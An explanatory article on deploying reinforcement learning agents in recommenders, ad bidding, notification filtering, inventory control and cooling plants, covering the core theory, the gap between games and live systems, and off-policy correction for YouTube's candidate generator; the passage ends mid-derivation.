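# Deploying reinforcement learning agents in recommender and control systems

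## What reinforcement learning assumes in games and what live systems provide

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for what follows. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, but a reinforcement learning program has to work out from the scores alone which of its choices were good. The approach became widely known in the 2010s, when researchers combined it with deep neural networks to build programs that learned to play Atari video games and beat the strongest human players at Go. Companies have since applied related methods to video recommenders, advertising auctions and the cooling plants of large buildings, though these settings lack most of the features that made the games tractable.

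### The decision problem

When someone finishes a video, a recommender picks the next one. The program that chooses is the agent, and everything it deals with (the viewer, the app, the catalogue) is the environment. At each step the agent receives a state, which is the information it has when choosing. Here, that is the viewer's watch history, the time of day and the device. The agent's action is to pick one video. The environment then returns a reward, such as the minutes watched, and a new state that includes the video just shown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a YouTube system of this kind, in which a neural network condenses the watch history into the state and the agent chooses from on the order of a million videos.

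A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action, or a probability for each action, in a given state. "Always show the most popular video in the viewer's language" is a policy, and so is a network that assigns a probability to every item in the catalogue. The agent's aim is to make the return as large as possible. The return is the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones usually discounted:

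r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a minute watched ten videos from now counts for about a third of a minute watched now. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the agent effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is ten steps at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. A clip with a misleading thumbnail may add three minutes of watch time but spoil the rest of the viewer's evening, and an agent with γ near zero has no reason to avoid it.

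A value function is a learned estimate of the expected return from a state, or from taking an action in a state. The second kind is usually written Q(s, a).

The formal model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving to each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. This assumption is convenient but false for a recommender's model of a viewer, since the recommender cannot observe her mood or who else is in the room. When the agent observes only part of the true state, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. Defining the state as the entire history always restores the Markov property, as Gazi and colleagues point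 out, but such a state may be far too large to work with. In practice, engineers compress the history, which may discard information that matters.

### How the agent learns

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a) on the assumption that the agent will act as well as possible afterwards, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. It relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Suppose the current estimate for showing our viewer a cooking video is 22 minutes. She watches for 8, and in the new state the best available video has an estimate of 20. With γ = 0.9, the target is 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 26, so the algorithm raises the estimate of 22 slightly. Over many such updates, rewards that arrive late in a session come to affect the estimates for the earlier choices that led to them. The target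 uses the best next action regardless of what the agent did next, so Q-learning can train on data from a different policy, which is called off-policy learning. With a million videos, however, finding the best next action means taking the maximum over a million estimates, and the logs contain too little data to support most of them.

Policy-gradient methods skip the value estimates and adjust the policy itself. The agent acts, records the return G that followed each choice, and changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

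E[ Σ G · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. In words: make each choice more likely in proportion to how well things went afterwards. If a cooking video preceded 26 minutes of viewing and a news clip preceded 5, the cooking video gets the larger push, and because the probabilities must sum to one, other videos lose ground. The method needs no maximum over the catalogue. It is noisy, however, since a good evening can follow a poor recommendation, and the formula assumes that the current policy produced the data. Old logs need a correction.

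Actor-critic methods use both a policy, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic, which estimates the value of the actor's choices. Training alternates between improving the critic's estimates and shifting the actor towards actions with high estimated value. The updates are steadier because the critic's estimates draw on many sessions, while a single return reflects only one, but errors in those estimates carry over to the actor. The critic does not have to be deployed. In a bidding system at Meta that Rawat describes, engineers discard it after training, so they can give it more information than the live bidder will have.

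Some problems can be modeled as contextual bandits, in which actions earn rewards but do not change later states. Gazi and colleagues define a contextual bandit as a Markov decision process that lasts a single step. A recommender fits this definition if its designers treat each visit as independent, with a video as the action and the minutes watched as the reward. The agent then needs much less data to learn because it does not have to estimate how an action affects later rewards. This simplification fails when today's video changes what the viewer wants tomorrow or whether she comes back.

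Whether a problem needs sequential reinforcement learning or only a bandit is partly an empirical question. According to Rawat, Facebook's Horizon platform fits a model of next states and rewards to the logs before anyone trains a policy. If nothing in the state helps predict the next state, the problem has no sequential structure. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts reward, a bandit is enough. The platform's engineers chose the sequential version for push notifications because much of a notification's value arrives long after the decision to send it. An engineer may also use a bandit algorithm in an environment known to be sequential. Ignoring the future adds systematic error but reduces noise, so the bandit can work better when there is little data.

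### What the games supplied

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues began the Atari work in 2013 with *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Q-learning to train a neural network on seven games from the screen's pixels, with the same network design and settings for every game. Their method beat earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. Consecutive frames are very similar, which disrupts training, so the program stored its last million frames and learned from random samples of them. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on the 2015 successor, reports that performance deteriorated severely without this "experience replay".

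In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that experts had thought such play at least ten years away. AlphaGo had first learned from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it learned. A network proposes move probabilities and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both to examine continuations and produce better move probabilities. The program plays itself using these improved probabilities, and the network then trains to match them and to predict the actual winner. After about three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement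 Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to chess and shogi with no knowledge beyond the rules. In chess, the program surpassed Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games.

Four conditions made these results possible. The first is an effectively unlimited supply of trials. In *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, Daley and Amato (2021) ran a 200-million-frame Atari experiment in nine hours on one desktop graphics card. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is about 39 days of continuous play.

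The game environment could also be reset on command. AlphaGo Zero's search used the rules to simulate continuations from any position, then returned to that position to try another. Resetting still carried risks, and Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier project that trained repeatedly on identical game sequences and learned strategies that exploited design flaws in several Atari games.

Games have a known score. The reward in Atari was the change in the points on the screen, and in Go it was a win or a loss, so researchers didn't have to debate what the agent should optimize.

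Finally, failure in games had no real consequences. The 2013 Atari agent began by choosing every action at random, and after a million frames it still chose one in ten that way. This is the standard trade-off between exploration, trying actions of uncertain worth, and exploitation, taking the action that currently looks best. A recommender on the same schedule would start by showing real people only random videos, then continue to pick one in ten at random indefinitely. Rawat calls the researcher's position in work with games "simulator omnipotence".

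### Nine challenges, or two

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester of Google Brain and DeepMind, lists how real systems differ from simulators. The systems it considers include control systems, software and recommenders.

1. The agent must often learn from fixed logs of the incumbent, meaning the controller, ranker or rule set already in service.
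2. If it learns on the real system, it gets few samples and must perform acceptably while it learns.
3. States and actions may have many continuous dimensions, or the actions may form a huge catalogue.
4. The system has safety constraints that the agent should never, or almost never, violate, during training as well as afterwards.
5. The agent sees only part of the state, so hidden wear in a motor or a change in a user's mood looks like randomness or drift.
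6. Owners often cannot write down the reward in full, since they want several things at once and care about the worst-served user as well as the average one.
7. Operators want to understand why a policy acts as it does, especially after an error.
8. The policy must decide at the system's own pace, which means milliseconds for a recommender and minutes for a building.
9. Sensors, equipment or rewards may lag, and a recommender may wait weeks to learn whether a suggestion was any good.

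The nine difficulties listed in "Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning" make each other worse. Logs from a well-run plant contain hardly any safety violations, so an agent can learn little from them about the limits it must respect. A real system also can't be sped up, and there is usually only one of it, so researchers can't gather data quickly from hundreds of parallel copies as they do with games. The paper illustrates the difficulties with a simulated humanoid modified to present all nine, a forerunner of the later benchmark suite.

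Gazi and colleagues attribute the gap between games and live systems to two recurring challenges. The agent cannot interact extensively with the target environment or an accurate simulator of it, and the environment changes significantly between deployments. Neither challenge applied to the agent that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained entirely in the simulator and then ran as a fixed policy, because it competed in the same game it had trained on. Both challenges apply to HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that decides when to prompt people to walk. Its first deployment served sedentary adults in the American Midwest, the next two served people with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and the fourth served adults with obesity in the Southwest. Users who find the prompts tiresome may also delete the app before the agent has learned much about them.

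Gazi and colleagues' shorter list describes the data problem well, and it is clearer about changes between deployments, which the longer list mostly treats as drift. Engineers may add actions, replace sensors or serve a new population, and the old policy then needs redesign as well as retraining. But the two challenges on the shorter list do not cover all nine on the longer one. Even with unlimited interaction with viewers, engineers would still have to decide whether minutes watched is the right reward and explain the policy to the people who run it. The review is also limited to systems that interact with people, so problems such as a chiller's safety limits are not its main concern.

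How little interaction is "little"? Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, worked with buildings whose systems record data every five minutes. That yields about 300 samples a day and around 10,000 in a month. The first Atari agent trained on ten million frames, and ten million five-minute steps would take 95 years. The facility manager, meanwhile, expected the agent to match the existing controller within a few weeks. (A row of temperatures and flow rates is not equivalent to a video frame, so the comparison is only rough, but no plausible adjustment closes a gap of that size.)

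Large online services collect plenty of data, but their logs can lack coverage, the extent to which they contain the states and actions that a new policy would reach. A recommender can record a billion views and still have no evidence about a video it never showed. The Meta bidding project logged some 1.2 billion one-minute steps, but the data lacked coverage because they stayed close to what the existing system already did. According to Rawat, random variation with a standard deviation of 5 percent around the existing bids was near the most that the platform would accept, and it reduced performance by about half a percent during data collection.

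### Where the agent sits in a larger system

Production recommenders work in stages, unlike the single agent described so far, which chooses one video. They do this because no elaborate model can score millions of items in the milliseconds available. First, several fast candidate generators each nominate a short list from the whole catalogue. A slower, more accurate model then ranks the pooled nominations. Many systems also re-rank the top of the list as a whole, for instance to avoid five near-identical videos in a row or to apply a business rule. The YouTube policy that Rawat describes was one of many candidate generators, so its action was to nominate a video, and a separate ranker determined whether the viewer saw it. A policy at the ranking stage would instead output scores or an order for a few hundred items, and one at the re-ranking stage would arrange a finished list.

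Physical plants have a comparable division, called supervisory control. The agent chooses setpoints, which are target values such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller, and ordinary feedback controllers continuously adjust valves and motors to reach them. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, the agent sent new setpoints every five minutes, along with commands to switch equipment on or off. The building's management system checked each instruction for safety and could alter it before it reached the machines.

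In both arrangements, the surrounding software is part of the agent's environment. Luo and colleagues make this explicit in their formal model, where the management system helps determine the transition from one state to the next. Similarly, a ranker is part of the environment of the candidate generator that feeds it. If another team replaces the ranker, the same nomination can lead to a different page and a different reward, even though the viewers and the catalogue have not changed.

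## Deciding which part of a system the agent controls

In most documented deployments, engineers give the agent one narrow decision inside a system that already works. YouTube's agent nominates candidate videos, and the agents in cooling plants choose setpoints. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, the agent estimates the future value of having a driver in each location, and a conventional matching algorithm uses those estimates to pair drivers with riders. Rawat describes a Chinese budget hotel chain whose agent recommended only an average discount of 10, 20 or 30 percent for the unsold rooms. A conventional optimizer then divided the rooms among direct bookings, members and travel agencies. Managers would not act on an allocation they could not explain, but they were used to thinking about average discounts.

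An agent that picks one of three discounts, the largest being 30 percent, has far less to explore than one that chooses among all possible ways to divide the rooms. The hotel also keeps an optimizer that already enforces its capacity limits, so the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error to avoid double-booking rooms.

### Checking whether the problem is sequential

A contextual bandit may be enough for a narrow decision, but engineers often don't know in advance whether it is. *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019) gives the example of a software engineer who cannot tell whether product recommendations have much effect on customers' later preferences.

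Facebook's Horizon platform checks for this with a model that predicts next states and rewards. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that replaces one of the model's inputs at a time with its average value and measures how much worse the predictions become.

The first check tests for sequential structure by masking the state features and checking whether the next-state predictions change. The tool also masks the action. If masking the action doesn't change the predictions, the action has no visible influence on what follows, and engineers should reconsider what the agent controls. The second check searches for a state feature that connects actions to later rewards. The tool varies the logged actions, identifies which predicted features of the next state change, and tests whether those features also help predict reward. For notifications, "days since the person last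 opened the app" could be such a feature if sending a notification changes it and it predicts later activity.

Gauci and colleagues call these checks heuristics and do not expect them to catch every badly posed problem. Two features that carry the same information can both look unimportant, because masking one leaves the other in place. Logs can also bias the predictive model. If the old system mostly sent notifications to active people, the model may overestimate the notifications' effect by including activity that would have happened anyway.

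A more formal approach is to test whether the environment is a bandit while the agent learns. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) presents an algorithm that updates the probability of this as data arrive, and acts accordingly. In experiments it lost less reward than Zanette and Brunskill's earlier methods, both in bandits and in sequential problems. But because it learns by interacting with the environment, a team can't use it to decide in advance whether that interaction is worthwhile. Horizon's checks are cruder, but they need only existing logs.

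### Push notifications at Facebook

Facebook used to filter push notifications with supervised models that predicted the probability of a click and of a meaningful interaction, then decided what to send using a weighted sum of these predictions. These scores did not capture a notification's delayed value, and a high score did not show that the notification made any difference. For example, someone who opens the app every hour will probably see the post even without the notification.

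The policy that Gauci and colleagues trained to replace this filter has two actions, send and drop. The state describes the person and the candidate notification, and each person's stream of candidates forms one sequence. Interactions and activity on Facebook earn reward, while each send carries a penalty. A deep Q-network, the kind of value network used for Atari, estimates the value of each action. The system then computes

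σ(Q(send) − Q(drop)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and sends the notification if the result reaches a threshold. Suppose the estimates for an occasional user are 3.2 for sending and 2.7 for dropping. The difference of 0.5 gives a score of 0.62, so at a threshold of 0.6 the notification goes out. For a heavy user the estimates might be 9.1 and 9.0. She is more likely to click, but her score is only 0.52, and the system drops the notification because she will be active without it. (Rawat describes σ as the probability of sending. In Gauci and colleagues' own rule it is a score that either reaches the threshold or doesn't, with some exploration added in service.)

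A separate proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller sets the threshold. PID controllers are a standard engineering device for keeping a quantity near its target, and they respond to the current error, the accumulated past error, and how fast the error is changing. This one keeps the proportion of notifications sent close to that of the previous system by raising the threshold if the new policy starts to send too many. The agent therefore chooses which notifications go out but has little influence over how many. This protects users if the value estimates drift upwards, and it makes the comparison with the old system more informative because the agent cannot outperform it simply by sending more.

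Each entry in Horizon's logs records the state, action and reward, along with the sequence the decision belongs to and its place in that sequence, so that software can later join each state to the next one. The entry can also list the actions available at the time, which lets Q-learning take its maximum over only those actions. It also records the probability with which the system chose its action. Engineers need this probability for off-policy evaluation, which estimates from logs how a policy would perform without running it.

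The log entry stores separate metrics, such as clicks and sends, rather than a finished reward, and engineers supply a weight for each metric at training time. A team that wants to double the penalty for sending can retrain on the same logs. Some outcomes arrive hours or days later, so product teams also log a key to match each decision with its eventual result.

Gauci and colleagues ran an A/B test that randomly assigned users to the new policy or the existing supervised system. The new policy performed about as well as the supervised system at first, then outperformed it as engineers retrained it daily on data from its own decisions. A similar policy for people who manage Facebook pages improved activity without lowering notification quality, whereas earlier supervised models had always improved one by worsening the other. Gauci and colleagues call the improvement in push notifications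 significant but give no effect size, so the case is better evidence of how to fit an agent into a product than of how much the agent adds.

### Tuning a trusted bidder at Meta

Advertisers set a budget, and the advertising platform chooses each auction bid on their behalf. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues warn in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (2023) that even a slightly suboptimal policy can cost a large platform millions of dollars within hours. Advertisers also want to understand how the platform spends their money.

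Meta already had a bidding rule that satisfied them. Every minute, a formula with a couple of dozen numerical parameters turns facts about a campaign into a bid, which the auction software then scales by the estimated chance of a conversion, such as a purchase. Korenkevych and colleagues kept the formula and used reinforcement learning only to find better values for its parameters. They illustrate the idea with a simpler rule than Meta's own:

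new bid = previous bid + Kₚ × current error + Kᵢ × sum of errors so far

In a controller that paces an advertising campaign's spending, the error might be how far the share of the budget spent lags behind the share of advertising opportunities that have passed. The agent could change only the controller's proportional and integral gains, Kₚ and Kᵢ.

During training, the formula serves as the actor in an actor-critic method, with a neural network as the critic. Because the formula is differentiable, the critic's estimates of the return show how to adjust each parameter:

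effect of Kₚ on return = effect of the bid on return × effect of Kₚ on the bid

Suppose spending lags by 0.1, and the critic estimates that raising the bid by one unit would add 2 to the return. Raising Kₚ by one unit raises the bid by 0.1, which would add 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the return, so training moves Kₚ up slightly. The algorithm averages such effects over large batches of logged minutes. A second network controls how much the bids vary around the formula's output during training. After training, engineers discard both networks and deploy only the tuned parameters. Meta's servers run the same formula as before, so the bids take the same amount of computation and are as easy to explain.

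The agent trains entirely on logs, so nothing corrects the critic when it overestimates the value of an unfamiliar bid. Korenkevych and colleagues used a modified form of conservative Q-learning, which penalizes high value estimates for actions that the logs do not support. In a simulator, weak penalties made training unstable, and a strong penalty left the policy almost unchanged. An intermediate penalty improved performance by more than 0.5 percent.

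The gain was smaller in live traffic, where Meta ran two week-long A/B tests, each covering about 50 billion ad impressions. Before launch, the tuned parameters improved the main performance metric by 0.17 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.30). After launch, engineers restored the old parameters for a test group, and the new ones performed 0.16 percent better (interval 0.03 to 0.27). The gain is unlikely to be due to chance because the two tests agree so closely, although the lower ends of both intervals are near zero.

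### A learned layer over Pinterest's PID controller

*Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh et al., 2026) describes RLBP, a system built on top of an existing PID controller. RLBP still uses its neural network after training, but only once a day. The controller's three coefficients determine how strongly bids respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. One fixed set of coefficients cannot suit hundreds of thousands of campaigns with different budgets and deadlines.

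Each morning, the agent independently lowers, keeps or raises each campaign's first two coefficients, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible actions per campaign. It leaves the third alone because the rate-of-change signal is noisy. If engineers allow changes of 20 percent, for example, the agent multiplies each of the two coefficients by 0.8, 1 or 1.2. A daily job writes the choices to a lookup table, and the PID controller uses them to adjust bids every few seconds without calling the network.

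Pinterest can explore at random because its agent has only nine actions, all close to settings that already work. It reserves part of each campaign's budget for choosing among them at random, whereas choosing bids at random would often be unacceptable. Meta's approach learns from every minute of bidding but produces one set of parameters for all campaigns. Pinterest's agent learns from only one decision per campaign per day, but it can give a small campaign near its deadline different settings from a large one that has just started.

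Zhou and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the deployed agent is solving a contextual bandit problem. They did this to avoid the errors that arise in offline training when value estimates depend on other value estimates. The campaign's future still matters, but engineers account for it by hand. The network makes separate predictions for budget use and cost per click, both relative to the existing system, and RLBP scores each action as

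Q(budget use) − β(d) × Q(cost per click)

where d is the number of days remaining. Early in a campaign, unspent money can roll over, so β is large and the agent favours cheap clicks. As the deadline approaches, β shrinks and spending the budget becomes more important. Engineers can change this trade-off without retraining the network.

In a seven-day A/B test, RLBP reduced cost per click by a statistically significant 0.25 percent while revenue stayed flat. For campaigns that ended during the test, revenue rose by an estimated 0.43 percent and cost per click by an estimated 0.18 percent, consistent with the intended shift towards spending. Pinterest then spent two months comparing RLBP with a small share of traffic that kept the default settings. Cost per click was 0.98 percent lower for campaigns with at least a week left and 0.72 percent lower for the rest. Zhou and colleagues did not test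 these differences for statistical significance because the comparison group was much smaller, and they treat the A/B test as the controlled estimate.

### DeepStock runs a whole replenishment operation

Alibaba gave its agent, DeepStock, a much larger role. DeepStock decides how much of each product to order for each warehouse on Tmall, Alibaba's retail platform. Its output is the order itself, rather than a suggestion passed to an older optimizer. By October 2025 it covered all the stock that Alibaba manages there, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

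Even so, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, built a rule from classical inventory theory into the policy. The neural network does not choose the order directly. It chooses a target for total stock, and a formula does the rest:

order = max(target stock − stock on hand and inbound, 0)

Suppose the target for a kettle is 500 units, with 180 in the warehouse and 200 on the way. The order is 500 − 380 = 120. If the network raises the target to 800 ahead of a promotion, the order becomes 420. If sales stall with the target still at 500, and there are 350 kettles in the warehouse and 200 on the way, the total of 550 exceeds the target, so the order is zero. A network that chose orders directly would have to learn from experience not to order more kettles when the warehouse is full.

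A second modification ties the target to demand. The network outputs coefficients for recent and longer-term sales, short- and long-range forecasts, and a constant. The policy multiplies each quantity by its coefficient and adds up the results. If the kettle recently sold 100 units a week and the forecast is 140, coefficients of 1.5 and 2.5 give a target of 1.5 × 100 + 2.5 × 140 = 500. For a product that sells a hundred times as much, the same coefficients give 50,000. This helps one network serve both slow and fast sellers. Alibaba's earlier reinforcement learning system needed a separate model for each group of similar products and a dedicated team of scientists to maintain them.

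Both modifications make sensible policies easier to find, but neither rules out bad orders. The network also takes the current stock as input, so it could in principle learn targets that cancel out the subtraction.

Alibaba could give the agent this much control partly because it could test orders without placing them. Xie and colleagues model demand as independent of the orders, so they can use 90 days of recorded demand to calculate how any ordering policy would have affected the stock. The main gap in the records is the demand for products after they sold out, which Alibaba estimates by extrapolating from the time at which the stock ran out.

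The target-stock formula also reduced the work of tuning. Deep reinforcement learning depends heavily on hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the size of each update. Xie and colleagues tested deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Both are standard methods with at least ten hyperparameters that may need adjusting. They counted how many configurations they had to try before each method beat a third, less sensitive method, which learns directly from the total cost of simulated inventory histories. With the formula, the count fell from 17 to 11 for DDPG and from 32 to 7 for PPO.

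Those counts come from one synthetic dataset with only 20 product histories for training and validation. On Alibaba's historical data, where one DDPG trial takes about 24 hours, the researchers allowed each version ten trials. Without either modification, DDPG held stock 6.1 days longer than with both, and its share of days out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher. A longer search might have narrowed that gap, but few teams can spend months on tuning.

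Alibaba judges the policy in service by two measures. Turnover time is average stock divided by average daily sales, or roughly how many days a unit sits in the warehouse. The stockout rate is the share of days on which a product runs out. Ordering less improves the first and usually worsens the second, so a policy has to do well on both. Xie and colleagues report these changes:

| Period and products | Compared with | Turnover time | Stockout rate |
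|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 pilot, 10% of imported products | The other 90%, before and after the change | −9.53 days | −0.83 percentage points |
| April 2025 rollout, imported products | A simulation of the incumbent | −1 day | No distinguishable change |
| April 2025 rollout, domestic products | A simulation of the incumbent | −2 days | No distinguishable change |
| July–August 2025, imported products | The same months of 2024 | −20% | Not noticeably worse |

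The pilot's result is the most striking but the least representative, because Alibaba chose products with serious inventory problems. Some of them might have recovered without a new policy. By April 2025 the new policy covered all imported products and 87 percent of domestic ones, which left too few on the old system for a similar comparison. Analysts instead simulated what the old system would have done with the actual delivery times. Errors in the simulation could look like gains, but this comparison covers most of the catalogue, so its one to two days is a better guide than the pilot's nine and a half. The comparison with 2024 does not control for anything else that changed in a year. Alibaba estimates that the rollout reduced its stock by 350 million yuan, from an average of 5 billion, and saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

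### What a narrow role costs

Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge that their design limits what Meta can gain. Training can find the best values for the formula's parameters, but it can't find a bidding strategy the formula can't express. Because the agent learns from logs, its estimates are reliable only for policies fairly close to the one that produced the data. Pinterest's nine actions limit the range and precision of its adjustments. At Facebook, a controller that holds notification volume near its old level would keep the agent from halving it, even if people would be better off with half as many notifications.

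According to Rawat, well-measured gains from deployed systems are typically about one or two percent. The gains may be small partly because the agents have narrow roles and partly because the existing systems were already good. The hotel agent had one of the narrowest roles, yet in a pilot at five hotels, revenue per available room rose by 11.8 percent relative to a weighted mix of similar hotels. DeepStock brought a larger improvement for domestic products, which Xie and colleagues attribute partly to the simpler ordering method that Alibaba had been using for them. None of these teams reports a live comparison between a narrow and a broad version of the same agent, so we don't know how much a narrow role limits the gains.

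Giving the agent a broader role would also bring back problems that a narrow role avoids. Facebook's logs contain no reactions to notifications that the system dropped, so its engineers cannot replay history as Alibaba's can. Zhou and colleagues are considering finer or continuous adjustments to Pinterest's coefficients, but they expect these to require broader exploration, more safeguards and more reliable evaluation before launch.

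## Training a recommender on logged user behaviour

A recommender can learn how someone responds to a video only by showing it to them. It cannot learn by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, and YouTube's engineers did not think a simulator could reproduce their viewers realistically. They trained their candidate generator mainly on logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what people did next. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes the method.

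REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, assumes that the current policy made the choices in the training data, which was not true at YouTube. New data arrived every few hours, and training updated the policy many times before engineers deployed a new version, so even the recommender's own logs came from an older version of its policy. The recommender also learned from the logs of YouTube's other recommenders, which chose videos in very different ways.

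### How the logs mislead a learner

A video appears in the logs only when the old policy showed it. If the old policy showed one video ten times as often as another, REINFORCE makes ten times as many updates in its favour, regardless of which video is better.

Chen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation of ten items whose rewards are simply 1 to 10. The logging policy, which produced the data, prefers the worst items. It shows item 1 in 10 of every 55 rounds, item 2 in 9, and so on down to item 10, which it shows only once. An uncorrected learner ends up choosing each item with a probability proportional to

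reward × logging frequency

The learner picks each item in proportion to its reward times the probability that the logging policy picks it. This product is 10 × 1/55 for item 10 and 1 × 10/55 for item 1, so the learner picks the best and worst items equally often, about 4.5 percent of the time each. It picks items 5 and 6 most often. Its average reward is 5.5 per round, which is better than the logging policy's 4 but no better than choosing at random. Always picking item 10 would give 10. More data of the same kind would not help, because the learner has already converged.

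On a real service, this bias creates a "rich get richer" effect. The new policy nominates a video often because the old one did, and the resulting logs then favour that video again.

### Importance weights

The standard remedy is to multiply each logged example by an importance weight, the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's:

w = π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

If the new policy π would show a video 6 percent of the time and the logging policy μ showed it 2 percent of the time, each logged showing counts three times.

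This works because the logging frequency cancels out. Action a appears in the logs with frequency μ(a), so the average update is

Σ μ(a) × [π(a) / μ(a)] × r(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ log π(a)

The right-hand side is the update that the new policy would get from its own choices. In the ten-item simulation, the corrected learner settles on item 10 despite the skewed logs. However, the logging policy must have shown every item at least occasionally, because weighting cannot recover the results of recommendations missing from the logs.

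Sessions with many decisions are harder to weight. The exact weight for one choice must account for how much more often the new policy would bring viewers to that state, and include a ratio for every later choice that affected the return. Because these ratios are multiplied together, ten choices that the new policy is twice as likely to make as the old one have a combined weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, or 1/1,024 if it is half as likely to make each one. A few sessions, determined largely by chance, would therefore dominate the training.

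Chen and colleagues therefore keep only the ratio for the current choice:

gradient ≈ average over the logs of [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the logged return after the choice. This first-order approximation is much less noisy than the exact version, but it is biased. It corrects for the old policy's choice of video in a given state, but not for how often the new policy would reach that state, or for the old policy's later choices. Suppose the old policy always followed a certain documentary with an irrelevant music clip, and the viewer left. The new policy would follow it with a second documentary that she would have enjoyed. The logged return still reflects the music clip, so training undervalues the first documentary. The bias is smaller when the two policies behave similarly.

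### Estimating the logging policy and capping the weights

Facebook's Horizon platform records the probability of each decision at the time of the decision. YouTube's team could not do this because it did not control many of the recommenders that produced the logs. Some were also deterministic, always choosing the same video in the same state, so their recorded probabilities would all have been 0 or 1.

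The team instead estimated the probabilities within the candidate generator's neural network. One output layer, or head, turns the viewer's state into the new policy's probability for each video. A second head uses the same state to predict which video the existing mixture of recommenders would show. The main head trains only on logged videos that earned some reward, while the second trains on all of them. Engineers also prevent the second head's errors from changing the shared state, so that learning to imitate the old system does not interfere with learning a better policy. Using a separate network for the logging policy took more computation and did not improve the results.

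This estimate also works for deterministic recommenders. If one recommender always shows video A to a certain kind of viewer and another always shows video B to the same kind of viewer, the second head learns how often each video appears in the combined logs.

Dividing by an estimate is risky when the estimate is small. If the old system showed a video once in 10,000 opportunities but the second head predicts once in 100,000, the weight is ten times too large. A weight can also be large for a good reason, because the new policy likes a video that the old one neglected. In either case, one person who happened to watch to the end could count for more than hundreds of ordinary views. Chen and colleagues cap the weights:

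w = min(π(a | s) / μ(a | s), e³)

Since e³ is about 20, a video's raw weight of 1,000 is reduced to about 20. This brings back some of the original bias for the most neglected videos, where the correction matters most. The team also tried rescaling the weights within each batch and penalizing the new policy for moving away from the logging policy. Neither improved the live metrics further.

In *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, Gupta (2025) treats noisy weights as a safety problem, since a policy trained on too few clicks can be worse than the one it replaces. One method in the thesis maximizes a lower confidence bound on the new ranking policy's performance instead of the estimated performance. The resulting policy is, with high probability, at least as good as the production policy, provided users click as the method assumes. Another method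 in the thesis does not need this assumption.

Gupta also derives the best baseline to subtract from the rewards before weighting them. Subtracting a constant makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. If the baseline is a typical view of 7 minutes and this view lasts 8, a weight of 20 multiplies 1 instead of 8. However, the thesis deals with contextual bandits, so these results do not solve the problem of multiplying ratios across a session.

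### From one video to a page of videos

With the standard correction, the policy moves towards always choosing the single best video. YouTube needs a page of them, and there are more than 10⁸² ways to choose 16 videos from a million, so an agent can't learn a value for each page. Chen and colleagues make the problem manageable with two assumptions:

1. The viewer interacts with at most one video on the page.
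2. A video's expected return does not depend on which other videos appear with it.

If we assume that a user watches at most one video from a page, and that a video's value doesn't depend on the other videos shown, then the value of a page is the sum of the values of its videos. The policy therefore needs to control only each video's chance of appearing. Neither assumption is strictly true, because people do watch two videos from the same page, and five near-identical clips compete with each other.

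Suppose the system fills a page by drawing K times from the policy and removing duplicates. A video with probability p on each draw misses all K draws with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so

chance of appearing = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Training should now raise this chance, not p itself. By the chain rule, the update is the same as before except for an extra multiplier, which is the rate at which the chance of appearing grows with p:

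K(1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹

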